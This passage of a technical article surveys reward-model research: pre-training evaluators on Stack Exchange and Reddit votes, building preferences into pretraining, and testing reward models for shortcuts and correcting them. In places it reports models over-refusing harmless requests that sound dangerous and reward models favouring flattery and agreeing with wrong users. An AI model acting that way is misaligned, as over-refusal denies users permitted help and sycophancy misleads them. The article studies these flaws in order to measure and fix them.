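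Pre-training on votes with the preference loss alone was typically worse than skipping that stage. It worked once the researchers added ordinary next-token training on the better text of each pair. Next-token training alone made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the combination. They suspect that the preference loss by itself lets a model rely on trivial features, such as length or common words.

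Finally, they replaced the less popular Reddit comment in each pair with one written by a language model. This worked better for the final tasks that contained model-written text, but not consistently for the ethical questions, which people had written. The same replacement may be worth trying when training an evaluator of chatbots, because Rosset and colleagues' forum-trained reward model did badly on chatbot answers.

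### Choosing a forum

The largest public study of the method is WorldPM, by Wang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team. To compare forums, they first collected 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each set. An answer's score was its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one if the asker had accepted it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

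| Training votes | Arena votes (PPE) | Checkable answers (PPE) | *RewardBench* | *RM-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Quora, filtered by a reward model | 62.2 | 62.9 | 85.4 | 74.4 |

Stack Exchange did best of the three forums on every test. The last row suggests that Quora's problem was its labels rather than its questions or answers, because Quora caught up when the researchers removed the pairs on which Qwen's own 72-billion-parameter reward model disagreed with the votes. Filtering Stack Exchange the same way added only half a point on *RewardBench*.

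Wang, Lin and colleagues decided against filtering, arguing that it trains the new model to reproduce the old model's judgments. As evidence, they trained a model on the pairs the filter would have discarded, and it scored as low as 15.8% on *RewardBench*. This doesn't show whether the discarded votes were mistakes or real preferences. The filter had selected pairs that contradict a reward model that scored 91.9%, so a model trained on them was bound to do badly either way.

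Most surprisingly, posts about mathematics trained a general evaluator nearly as well as the whole site did, even though they contain few examples of how to refuse a dangerous request or write a kind letter. Posts from Stack Overflow, the network's programming site, and from its 170 or so smaller sites also gave results within three points. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that human preferences carry over from one subject to another. It's also possible that the base model already represents general qualities such as relevance and soundness, and that any reasonable set of votes gets the scoring layer to use them. In that case, much of what the evaluator seems to have learned from the votes comes from general language training.

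They also report that the size of the vote gap didn't matter on average, which would make Stanford's suggested minimum gap unnecessary. On individual benchmarks, though, training on pairs with a gap of 11 votes or more gave scores 5 points higher on *RewardBench* and 4 points lower on *RM-Bench* than training on pairs with a gap of one or two.

### What 15 million pairs improved

For the main experiment, the researchers extracted every usable pair they could from Stack Exchange, about 15 million. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on each pair once and tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets.

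All three models got steadily better at spotting flawed answers, such as those that contained inserted factual errors or were well written but off topic. The loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by roughly the same percentage.

On questions with checkable answers, in subjects like coding, mathematics and science, the result depended on model size. The smallest model improved on none of the six tests. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the largest improved on all six. All three learned from the same votes, so the difference must come from the base models.

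Training on more votes did not improve results on the three subjective tests, which use Arena votes, HelpSteer2's annotations and GPT-4's labels. The loss soon levelled off or rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter one.

On safety, the models kept or improved their ability to handle harmful requests with more training, but later got worse on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the models had become too cautious, for example about weapons in a video game.

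They also highlight a sudden drop in the largest model's training loss after about 12.6 million pairs, which they call a "moment of epiphany". They suggest that the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences, but one drop in one run is weak evidence for that. The method's usefulness doesn't depend on the drop, because a version of the model saved at 5 million pairs had already produced substantial gains after further training.

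### How the models outgrew a preference for length

Length is easy to detect, and longer answers on Stack Exchange tend to get somewhat more votes. Very early in training, the model picked the right answer in 82% of held-out pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% where the shorter one had. Accuracy then stayed about the same on pairs where the longer answer had won, and rose slowly on the others, by roughly the same number of points with each doubling of the data.

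Suppose, for illustration, that the longer answer wins 60% of all pairs. A model with the early accuracies would choose the longer answer in

$$0.82 \times 0.6 + 0.43 \times 0.4 = 0.664$$

or about 66% of pairs, so it exaggerates the voters' preference. If its accuracy on the other pairs rose from 57% to 73%, it would choose the longer answer exactly as often as the voters did. To keep reducing its loss, the model has to find features that explain both kinds of pair, and these are more likely to concern the content.

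More training data and larger models weakened the correlation between WorldPM's choices and both length and formatting. But even after 15 million pairs, these features still correlated more strongly with the model's choices than with those of Stack Exchange's voters.

Wang, Lin and colleagues nonetheless argue that WorldPM became less attached to style than Arena's voters and GPT-4, and that this is why it seems not to improve on subjective tests. To check, they added a correction for style to the model's scores:

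$$R = \alpha\,(r_A - r_B) + \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3 + \beta_4 z_4$$

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature: length, lists, headings or bold type. The researchers chose α and the β values to fit the labels in the test set, then used R in the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the score difference. In effect, the correction adds the raters' style preferences to the model's score for everything else. It improved the results on Arena votes and on GPT-4's labels, and the improvement grew as training went on. One would expect this if style was affecting the model's scores less and less while still influencing the raters.

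The answers that WorldPM selected also got shorter. For each prompt in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two tests with an AI judge, WorldPM chose the best of 256 answers from a small Qwen chatbot. Arena-Hard's judge, whose instructions ask for concise answers, rated the selections highest after about 10 million training pairs. AlpacaEval's judge, whose instructions don't mention concision, rated the largest model's selections highest after only 0.6 million.

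### Whether forum voters and chatbot users want the same things

Style can't be the whole explanation. With the style correction, the largest model beat the middle one on Arena votes, but more training still didn't help either of them. The HelpSteer2 results are harder to explain, because they were flat and the correction barely changed them. Wang, Lin and colleagues call the lack of improvement an open question and suspect that forum preferences conflict with the tests in other ways too.

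A simpler explanation is that Stack Exchange voters and chatbot users have different preferences. People on Stack Exchange mostly want a technical problem solved, while Arena users also ask for stories, jokes and opinions. If so, more Stack Exchange votes would only give a more precise estimate of what Stack Exchange voters prefer, when the goal is to predict what chatbot users prefer.

A comparison within the WorldPM study gives this reading some support. The 7-billion-parameter models trained on Stack Exchange matched about 63% of Arena votes, whichever part of the site the pairs came from. The same base model matched 65.5% after training on about 800,000 pairs from the RLHFlow mixture, most of which compare answers written by language models. The gap is small and may partly reflect cleaner labels, but it suggests that Arena voters have some tastes that a model can learn from other data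 but doesn't learn from Stack Exchange.

Some Arena votes are plainly wrong. In an example from the WorldPM study, a visitor asked whether a+c always divides b+d when a divides b and c divides d. The visitor chose an answer that claimed to prove this over one with a correct counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13). WorldPM scored the counterexample 2.6 higher, equivalent to 93% confidence that it was the better answer. The researchers picked such cases to make their point, so the cases don't show how common these errors are.

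People also disagree with one another. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) analyses 10,794 Arena votes on creative and everyday requests and finds no single set of preferences behind them. This disagreement limits how well any evaluator can do on Arena votes, but it doesn't explain why the same base model does better with the RLHFlow mixture than with Stack Exchange.

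The type of evaluator may matter too. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests how well models predict writing preferences, using pairs chosen so that neither answer is objectively better. Reward models with a scoring layer got 52.7% right, barely above chance, and those with 27 billion parameters did worse than those with 7 billion. Reward models that reasoned in words before giving a verdict got 81.8%, so the preferences were predictable.

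A developer could collect pairs where a vote-trained model confidently contradicts the Arena vote and have experts review them. If most of the answers that won the vote contain errors, the voters were wrong. If both answers are usually sound, the disagreement is a matter of taste, and more forum votes won't help.

### The gains after final training

Preference pre-training is useful only if its effects last through the final round of training. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained reward models on three final datasets, starting from either the ordinary base model or WorldPM. The datasets were HelpSteer2, with about 7,000 pairs; about 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback; and the RLHFlow mixture of about 800,000 pairs, which already includes some Reddit votes.

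The main WorldPM results include a correction for style, which makes models without WorldPM look better than they are. On the hard chat questions in *RewardBench*, where the wrong answer often looks more impressive, a 7-billion-parameter model without WorldPM scored 62.5% before the correction and 81.3% after it. The correction relies on the test labels, which a reward model in use doesn't have, so the table gives uncorrected accuracy for the 72-billion-parameter model, first without WorldPM and then with it.

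| Test | 7,000 final pairs | 100,000 final pairs | 800,000 final pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes (PPE) | 62.2 → 65.5 | 62.1 → 64.5 | 67.6 → 68.3 |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.7 → 76.6 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 79.1 → 82.5 |
| Code (*RM-Bench*) | 61.2 → 69.3 | 65.8 → 68.6 | 71.9 → 72.8 |
| Hard chat questions (*RewardBench*) | 69.4 → 80.3 | 75.7 → 77.6 | 74.1 → 75.3 |
| Polished but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 76.3 → 85.8 | 84.5 → 85.9 | 83.2 → 81.9 |
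| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.0 → 70.1 | 68.6 → 67.9 | 63.7 → 62.7 |
| Average change over all 18 tests | +3.7 | +2.0 | +0.3 |

With 800,000 final pairs, seven of the 18 scores fell. Some of the changes are tiny. The percentages for the *RM-Bench* chat questions are consistent with a test of 258 pairs, so a loss of 1.55 points there is only four pairs. The study reports one run per setting, without error margins. The 7-billion-parameter model's average gains were larger, at 5.3, 2.5 and 2.4 points with the three datasets. Most of that gain came from spotting flawed answers, which the larger model was already better at.

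WorldPM followed by 7,000 annotated pairs beat 100,000 AI-labelled pairs alone on all six tests in the table. Against 800,000 pairs alone, it did better on three tests and worse on the other three, which included Arena votes and mathematics. Developers who are free to use a large public mixture can therefore get much of the benefit without training on votes first. The extra stage is most likely to help those who can't use such a mixture because they need the final judgments to come from a small group, such as a company's own specialists.

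Wang, Lin and colleagues also trained two reward models on Qwen's own preference data, one of them starting from WorldPM, and used each to train the chatbot QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning. The chatbot trained with the WorldPM version scored higher on all eight tests. The gains ranged from 1 to 8 points on Qwen's five internal tests, with the largest in coding, and were much smaller on two of the three public ones. An AI judge decided the results of at least most of these tests, and the researchers don't report the size of the internal dataset. No independent test of WorldPM appears to have been published.

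The WorldPM study also departs from two of the 2021 findings. It describes its approach as consistent with the "binary" method that Askell and colleagues recommended, but its pairs are the ordinary kind they called "ranked". It also uses the preference loss alone, without next-token training. WorldPM still helped, perhaps because its models and dataset were much larger or because Stack Exchange's votes are more reliable than Reddit's. Testing both departures on a small model would take little compute.

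### Putting preferences into general training

The extra stage could come even earlier. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) built preferences into next-token training itself. They automatically scored each sentence or line of the training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds, and the researchers later supplied the "good" marker when generating text. The method is similar to the relabelling trick that Askell and colleagues used, but it trains a model to write rather than to judge.

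The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. In the offensive language task, the average estimated probability that the model's output was toxic fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The model's general abilities were about the same as those of a model trained normally. The markers also worked well for avoiding personal information and following a style guide for Python code, although removing low-scoring files worked slightly better for code style.

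Adding the markers only for the last 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens of training reduced offensive text much less than using them throughout. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), reports a similar pattern when people or programs search for prompts that provoke bad output. In those tests, using markers throughout training always worked better than adding them for the last 330 million tokens, and usually better than adding them for the last 1.6 billion.

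The study is only indirect evidence about evaluators. Automated tools scored the text instead of human voters. An existing classifier rated its toxicity, a detection program looked for personal information, and a code checker counted style violations. The same tools graded the results. The models were tiny, and the study doesn't test whether such a model would make a better base for a reward model. Most developers also start from another developer's base model, so they can't change its general training.

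### Mixing the votes in, or doing without them

Votes can also be mixed with other preference data instead of being used in a separate stage. According to the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 on a mixture of its own annotations and public data, including SHP and Stack Exchange. Meta initially used the public data as a stopgap while it collected the annotations. The WorldPM study doesn't compare its two-stage method with a single mixture of the same pairs, so it can't show that the order of training matters.

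Several newer methods keep the large early stage but drop the votes. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) make their pairs from ordinary web pages. According to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), the chosen text is the real continuation of a page, and the rejected text is a continuation from elsewhere in the same batch. Fan, Li and colleagues report steady gains on both versions of *RewardBench*, with several base models, from 11 million tokens of mathematical web text, compared with the roughly 30 billion tokens used for WorldPM.

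These pairs don't record anyone's opinion of which text is better, so any gain must come from learning to check whether a text fits its context. A reward model learned to check relevance in much the same way from Rosset and colleagues' off-topic pairs. Some of WorldPM's gains may also come from this, especially on tests with off-topic answers, but the study has no comparison that would separate this effect from the effect of the votes.

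Other methods replace the votes with different signals:

- *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) first trains a reward model to tell the output of different language models apart. It then uses 150,000 manually labelled examples, each with three answers in order of preference.
- *GRAM-R²* (2025) has a reward model label new data and then learn from its own labels. This is cheap, but it could also reinforce whatever biases the model already has.
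- *WildReward* (2026) learns from real conversations between people and chatbots, without separately annotated pairs. Its models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, match or beat some conventional reward models with 70 billion.

If the trouble with forum votes is that they come from the wrong people, conversations with chatbots are the most promising of these sources.

### Deciding whether to add the stage

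Whether to train on votes first depends as much on the evaluator's purpose as on the amount of final data. WorldPM's gains are most consistent on questions with checkable answers. But Wang, Lin and colleagues note that automatic checks now handle most of the mathematics and coding in chatbot training, and that reward models are still indispensable mainly for subjective questions. For those, they recommend better annotation over more pre-training data. A developer who wants an evaluator of tone or creative writing would therefore do better to spend the money on annotators. Training on votes makes more sense if the evaluator has to catch confident, well-written mistakes that no program can check.

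Training the 72-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens takes a significant but not enormous amount of computation, about 1.3 × 10²² operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. That is roughly a tenth of what Askell and colleagues used for the general training of their largest model.

A pilot on a 7-billion-parameter model with 800,000 pairs would cost less than 1% of that. The developer could prepare three versions of the model: one with no extra stage, one trained on votes, and one trained on the same winning answers paired with answers to other questions. The developer could then train all three on the final dataset and compare them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on a set of polished but wrong answers. If the second and third versions do equally well, the votes add nothing. A pilot of this size will probably underestimate the gains on mathematics and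 code, since those appeared mainly in the largest model.

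## Testing a trained evaluator for shortcuts

An evaluator that relies on a shortcut does well only while the shortcut points to the better answer. Ye and colleagues define shortcut learning in reward models by a large drop in accuracy on new pairs in which the surface feature no longer correlates with the label. Suppose a reward model is right in 90% of pairs where the longer answer is better and in 50% of pairs where the shorter one is. It would score 82% on a test set where the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, but only 70% on one where the longer answer is better in half.

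To find a shortcut, a developer therefore has to vary the feature separately from the quality of the answer. The easiest way is to rewrite answers, which works on any trained evaluator, even one whose training data is secret. Retraining the evaluator without some of its data, or comparing it with an earlier version, takes more work but helps explain where a preference came from.

### Changing one feature at a time

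*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature: length, list structure, technical jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. To add jargon, for example, it turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The study compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so that both answers would contain the small, unrequested changes that any rewrite makes.

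They made 100 pairs per feature and collected three human judgments on each pair. For every evaluator, they measured how often it chose the answer with the feature and how often it disagreed with the majority of the three people. An evaluator that chose at random would get 50% on both.

The four reward models in the study were built on Gemma and Llama and trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork data. Averaged over the five features, they disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the answer with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. So the reward models didn't favour jargon overall, but they avoided it much less than people did.

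On structure, however, the reward models mostly agreed with people. They chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, people chose it about as often, and their choices conflicted in about 13% of cases. Without the human judgments, structure would have looked like the worst bias of the five. Three language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also departed from people's choices, most of all on length and vagueness.

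The human judgments are noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement among annotators on length, counting a 2–1 vote as two thirds. This means the annotators were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs that had a clear majority. For vagueness the figure was 57%, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves. Even an ideal evaluator would have disagreed with some of the close votes on length. Each rate also rests on only 100 pairs, so it could be off by about 10 points.

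Rewriting doesn't isolate a feature perfectly either. In the study's printed example of vagueness, the vague answer is a list of short points with headings, while the specific answer is written in paragraphs. Some of the apparent preference for vagueness could therefore come from a preference for lists.

### Whether the training labels explain the preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. When jargon was added to an otherwise similar answer, the reward models preferred the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, which is closer to the rate in the training pairs than to the 20.9% rate among people. A likely reason is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise, which is a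 good reason to choose an answer. The rewritten answers had the jargon without any extra expertise, and the training pairs probably gave the models little opportunity to learn the difference.

The labels explain the other preferences less well. Length, vagueness and flattery each had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices on the controlled pairs. Yet across all five features, the average correlation on controlled pairs was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. If the labels favoured long answers no more than people did, the models' preference for them must have come from something else, possibly the base model or another feature that tends to accompany length. The study can't settle this, because all four reward models it tested were trained on the same data.

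### Repairing a preference with counterfactual pairs

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues created counterfactual pairs. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature, sometimes mixed with examples from Arena. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

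| Feature | Change in preference for it | Change in conflicts with people | 95% interval for conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The average conflict rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon were clearly greater than chance. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each, worked about as well as training on each separately. Joint training reduced the preference for jargon to about 23%, close to the 20.9% found in people, and the preference for longer answers to 45.2%, still well above the 33.7% found in people.

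The answer with the feature is rejected in every new pair, so the model learns that the feature is bad rather than irrelevant. This is appropriate for needless jargon but not for lists, which people liked. A developer who wants a reward model to ignore a feature should add it to chosen answers as often as to rejected ones. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test rewrites, mostly from the same instructions, so the gains may be smaller on jargon from other writers.

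Ye and colleagues change the loss instead of the data. (They call their method PRISM, but it has nothing to do with the dataset of that name.) In simplified form, the loss for a pair is

$$\text{loss} = \ln\left(1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-\lambda_1 K)}\right) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho_j^2$$

K measures how alike the two answers are in the listed shortcut features, such as length and tone. It is close to 1 when they match and close to 0 when they differ greatly. A matching pair needs a larger lead to reach the same loss, which pushes the model to find differences in content. Each ρ is the correlation between the scores and one shortcut feature across a batch of training examples, and the last term penalises these correlations. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two corrections.

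Ye and colleagues report better accuracy on preference data that differs from the training data. However, longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, so a model that has to remove the correlation between length and score entirely may end up penalising length.

### Comparing seen and unseen pairs

Controlled pairs test only the features that a developer has thought of. In the experiment on PRISM and Community Alignment mentioned earlier, Verhoeven and colleagues searched for other features by looking for pairs that a reward model can judge only if it has trained on them. They trained the same small Llama model on 25 subsets of each dataset, leaving each pair out of five subsets. They included or left out all of a person's pairs together, so that a model couldn't learn that person's taste from their remaining pairs.

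For each pair, the researchers averaged the probability that the models gave to the recorded choice, and subtracted the average for models that hadn't seen the pair from the average for those that had. Here is how the measure works on three invented pairs:

| Pair | Seen | Unseen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full answer beats a thin one | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| A short answer beats a long one | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
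| Two answers on which people are divided | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Models that weren't trained on the short answer's win predict that the long answer will win, so models have to memorise the exception. They don't have to memorise the full answer's win, because they predict it even without training on it. The divided pair has the same difference of 0.05, although the models never learned to predict it, so both averages are needed as well as the difference.

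To find out which kinds of pair the models memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues described each answer by 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal. They trained a small network to predict the averages from these features and the datasets' own records. The network explained 52% of the variation on unseen pairs in PRISM and 38% in Community Alignment.

The models' close fit to strong preferences on training pairs, noted earlier, means that they had used much of their capacity to memorise easy pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss encourages this because it keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores widens. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would instead learn general rules for the obvious pairs and memorise the difficult ones. Their evidence from PRISM is weaker than it looks, because they had built each person's strength of preference into the training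 loss. For Community Alignment, they left it out of the loss and estimated it from other people's choices on the same prompt, and the pattern was at least as strong.

The models' reliance on which chatbot wrote an answer in PRISM is clearest in comparisons that a usually favoured chatbot lost. On these, models that had seen the pair did moderately worse than usual, and models that hadn't did much worse. The reward models ranked the chatbots much as the annotators did, with a rank correlation above 0.8, so recognising the chatbot is a reasonable way to guess which answer annotators preferred. But it fails when a good chatbot gives a bad answer, which is when an evaluator is most useful.

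The reward models also relied more on length and compliance for unseen pairs than for pairs in their training data. They predicted correctly when the longer or more compliant answer had won, but had to memorise pairs in which a shorter answer or a refusal had won. In PRISM, the chosen answer in the most heavily memorised pairs was often very brief, sometimes a single word.

The study probably exaggerates memorisation compared with ordinary practice, because its models trained for three passes over the data although accuracy was highest after one. By the end, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A smaller experiment with a model three times the size found the same patterns. The results are also associations, so they don't prove that length itself caused a prediction.

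Few developers will retrain a large model 25 times. A version of the test with fewer training runs leaves all answers from one chatbot, or all pairs from one group of annotators, out of training. It then compares the model's accuracy on those with its accuracy on a random sample of held-out pairs. Lower accuracy on the chatbot or group left out suggests that the model relies on who wrote or labelled the data.

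### What a reward model picked up and what it resisted

A comparison before and after training can link a preference to a particular dataset. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. One had trained on three datasets, which included web-based answers and summaries. The other had trained on the same three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked every answer in HH-RLHF for the presence of 19 features, and the researchers fitted the regression

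$$r = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Here r is the score, each x is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α captures whatever the two answers in a pair have in common. Revel and colleagues call β the feature's imprint. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 without HH-RLHF to 2.09 with it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that raises a harmless answer's chance of beating an otherwise similar harmful one from 30% to 89%. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, which lowers an eloquent answer's chance of beating an otherwise similar one that isn't eloquent from 80% to 69%. The two models share a base model and three datasets, so HH-RLHF is the likely cause of both changes.

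The study also measures "alignment resistance", the share of HH-RLHF pairs in which the reward model still scores the rejected answer higher after training on them. It was 26%, down from 43% for the model trained without HH-RLHF. The table divides the pairs by whether each model agreed with the label. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference between the answers in 73% of pairs, and the last column shows how often it agreed with the label in the rest.

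| Without HH-RLHF | With HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sides with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 48% | 86% |
| Disagrees | Agrees | 26% | 74% |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | 18% | 34% |
| Agrees | Disagrees | 8% | 47% |

In the 18% of pairs that neither model got right, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the reward model about twice as often as with the annotator. Revel and colleagues suspect that many of these pairs are ambiguous or badly labelled. The reward model and GPT-4 Turbo may also have learned a shared preference from general text that the annotators didn't have. Somebody would have to read a sample of the pairs to find out.

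Finally, the researchers had a language model change the tone of about 1,600 pairs without changing their meaning. The evaluator's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only positivity had a reliable effect. Making a chosen answer less positive, or a rejected answer more positive, raised the odds of a new error by about 12 or 13%.

The imprints are less certain than results from controlled pairs because features occur together. For instance, a harmless answer is often also a refusal, and the regression may attribute one feature's effect to the other. The feature marks also depended on which language model supplied them. But the before-and-after design is easy to copy. A developer who saves the reward model before adding each dataset can later measure what that dataset changed.

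### Which biases remain in strong reward models

The models in *SEAL* have only 435 million parameters. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger ones, including the Llama-based Skywork model that led the *RewardBench 2* ranking at the time. It also tested two Skywork models built on Qwen3, one model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older OpenAssistant model for comparison.

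To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school maths problems, because their answers can be made longer and stay correct. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a correct one padded to about 480. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The OpenAssistant model preferred the correct answer more often when it was padded, which is the familiar bias towards length. Several of the newer models did the opposite, sometimes preferring the short incorrect answer to the padded correct one. Their developers had chosen training data that discouraged a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

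A simple correlation would have missed this penalty. On *RewardBench 2*, the Llama-based Skywork model's scores rise slightly with length (a correlation of 0.27), presumably because the longer answers there are often better. The penalty shows up only when comparing answers that are equally correct but differ in length.

All five models penalized hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Every model also rated a wrong answer higher when it was stated confidently than when it was hedged.

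Fein and colleagues present two other biases as new in reward models, one of which concerns position. With the content held constant, accuracy on multiple-choice questions varied by 2 to 28% depending on where the correct option appeared. Position can therefore affect a reward model that scores one answer at a time, as well as judges that compare two.

The other concerns the writing style of particular language models. For 4,800 chatbot answers, the researchers measured how probable each answer was under one language model compared with the median of nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, or 4 to 16% of the variation in the ranking of rewards. This fits Verhoeven and colleagues' finding that reward models recognise who wrote an answer. However, the test doesn't hold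 quality constant, and some language models may assign higher probabilities to better answers. All five also still tended to agree with the user, even when the user was wrong.

The three Skywork models went through the same preference training, so differences between them probably come from their base models. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and noted which version scored highest. A well-calibrated model would prefer high confidence only on questions it could answer. The correlation between the confidence level of the top-scoring version and whether the model could answer the question was 0.35 for the Llama-based model and 0.18 for the Qwen-based model of the same size.

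### What a simple correction fixes

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases without retraining. To find a direction for wordiness, they average the model's hidden states for wordy answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. If p is that direction and h the hidden state for a new answer, the corrected hidden state is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

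Here p · h is how far the answer lies along the direction, and α is the strength of the correction. Suppose the scoring layer subtracts 0.3 points per unit of wordiness, and a padded answer lies at 4 and a concise one at 1. The padded answer then scores 0.9 points lower than an equally good concise one, enough to lose 71% of comparisons with it. Setting α to 1 removes this 0.9-point difference.

This correction narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers on the maths problems without reducing accuracy. On *RewardBench 2*, it cut the older model's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. When the models chose the best of 64 answers to other maths problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Similar corrections reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and the effect of position in three.

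The corrections had little effect on general accuracy. The average on *RewardBench 2* was 70.1% before and either 69.3% or 70.1% after, depending on the correction. The statistical test for harm was lenient, though, since only a loss of 5 points or more counted as meaningful.

A correction can also remove useful information. At full strength, the confidence correction raised the Qwen-based model's calibration from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered the Llama-based model's from 0.35 to 0.13. Half strength did not affect the Llama-based model, so the strength has to be tuned for each model. The direction may also need to be replaced. To select answers to everyday requests, the researchers computed a new direction from similar prompts.

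The method doesn't fix agreement with the user or sensitivity to a model's writing style. Correcting for user agreement reduced helpful agreement along with the harmful kind. Fein and colleagues expect the same difficulty with style, because it is too closely tied to content for a single direction to capture.

### A checklist of numbers

A developer can combine these tests into a short list for each feature. The example below uses invented results for length in a reward model trained partly on Arena votes.

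| What to compute | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the feature | Share of 200 controlled pairs in which the model, and the majority of at least three people, choose the longer answer | Model 65%, people 40% |
| Conflict rate | Share of those pairs on which the two disagree | 45% |
| Preference in the labels | Share of training pairs in which the longer answer is the chosen one | 58% |
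| Preference without one source | The model's preference after retraining without Arena | 48% |
| Accuracy with and against the shortcut | Held-out pairs that the longer answer won, then those that the shorter one won | 88%, 54% |
| Accuracy on a new writer | Held-out pairs from a chatbot left out of training, then a random sample of other held-out pairs | 68%, 75% |
| Cost of hedging | Accuracy on factual questions before and after adding a hedge to the correct answer | 82%, 61% |

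The model chose the longer answer in 130 of the 200 pairs, and people chose it in 80. They disagreed on 90 pairs, so the model alone chose the longer answer in 70 and people alone did in 20. If the model favored length no more than people did, those two numbers would be about equal and would rarely differ by more than 19 by chance. Correcting the model's extra preference for length could remove at most about 50 of the 90 disagreements. The other 40 are split evenly between the two directions and need a different explanation, such as noisy human votes or poor judgment of content.

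The model's 65% is higher than the labels' 58%, so it may be exaggerating the preference in the labels, although the training pairs differ in more than length. Retraining without Arena lowers the model's preference by 17 points, so the Arena votes are the most likely cause. The retrained model is still 8 points above people, which is close to the margin of error for 200 pairs. If the gap persists in a larger sample, the developer should check the other data sources and the base model. The same calculations work for headings, jargon or any other feature that GPT-4o or a similar model can add and remove.

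### Why a benchmark score isn't a substitute

The top-scoring reward model on *RewardBench 2* had most of the biases Fein and colleagues tested for. Large improvements can also fail to show up in benchmark scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual training reduced the preference for jargon by 26 points, but the average score on the original *RewardBench* hardly changed.

A shortcut can raise a benchmark score if the test resembles the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore recommend testing on groups of people or chatbots that were absent from training. They cite *RewardBench 2*, where scores fell markedly after Malik and colleagues removed prompts similar to those in common training sets.

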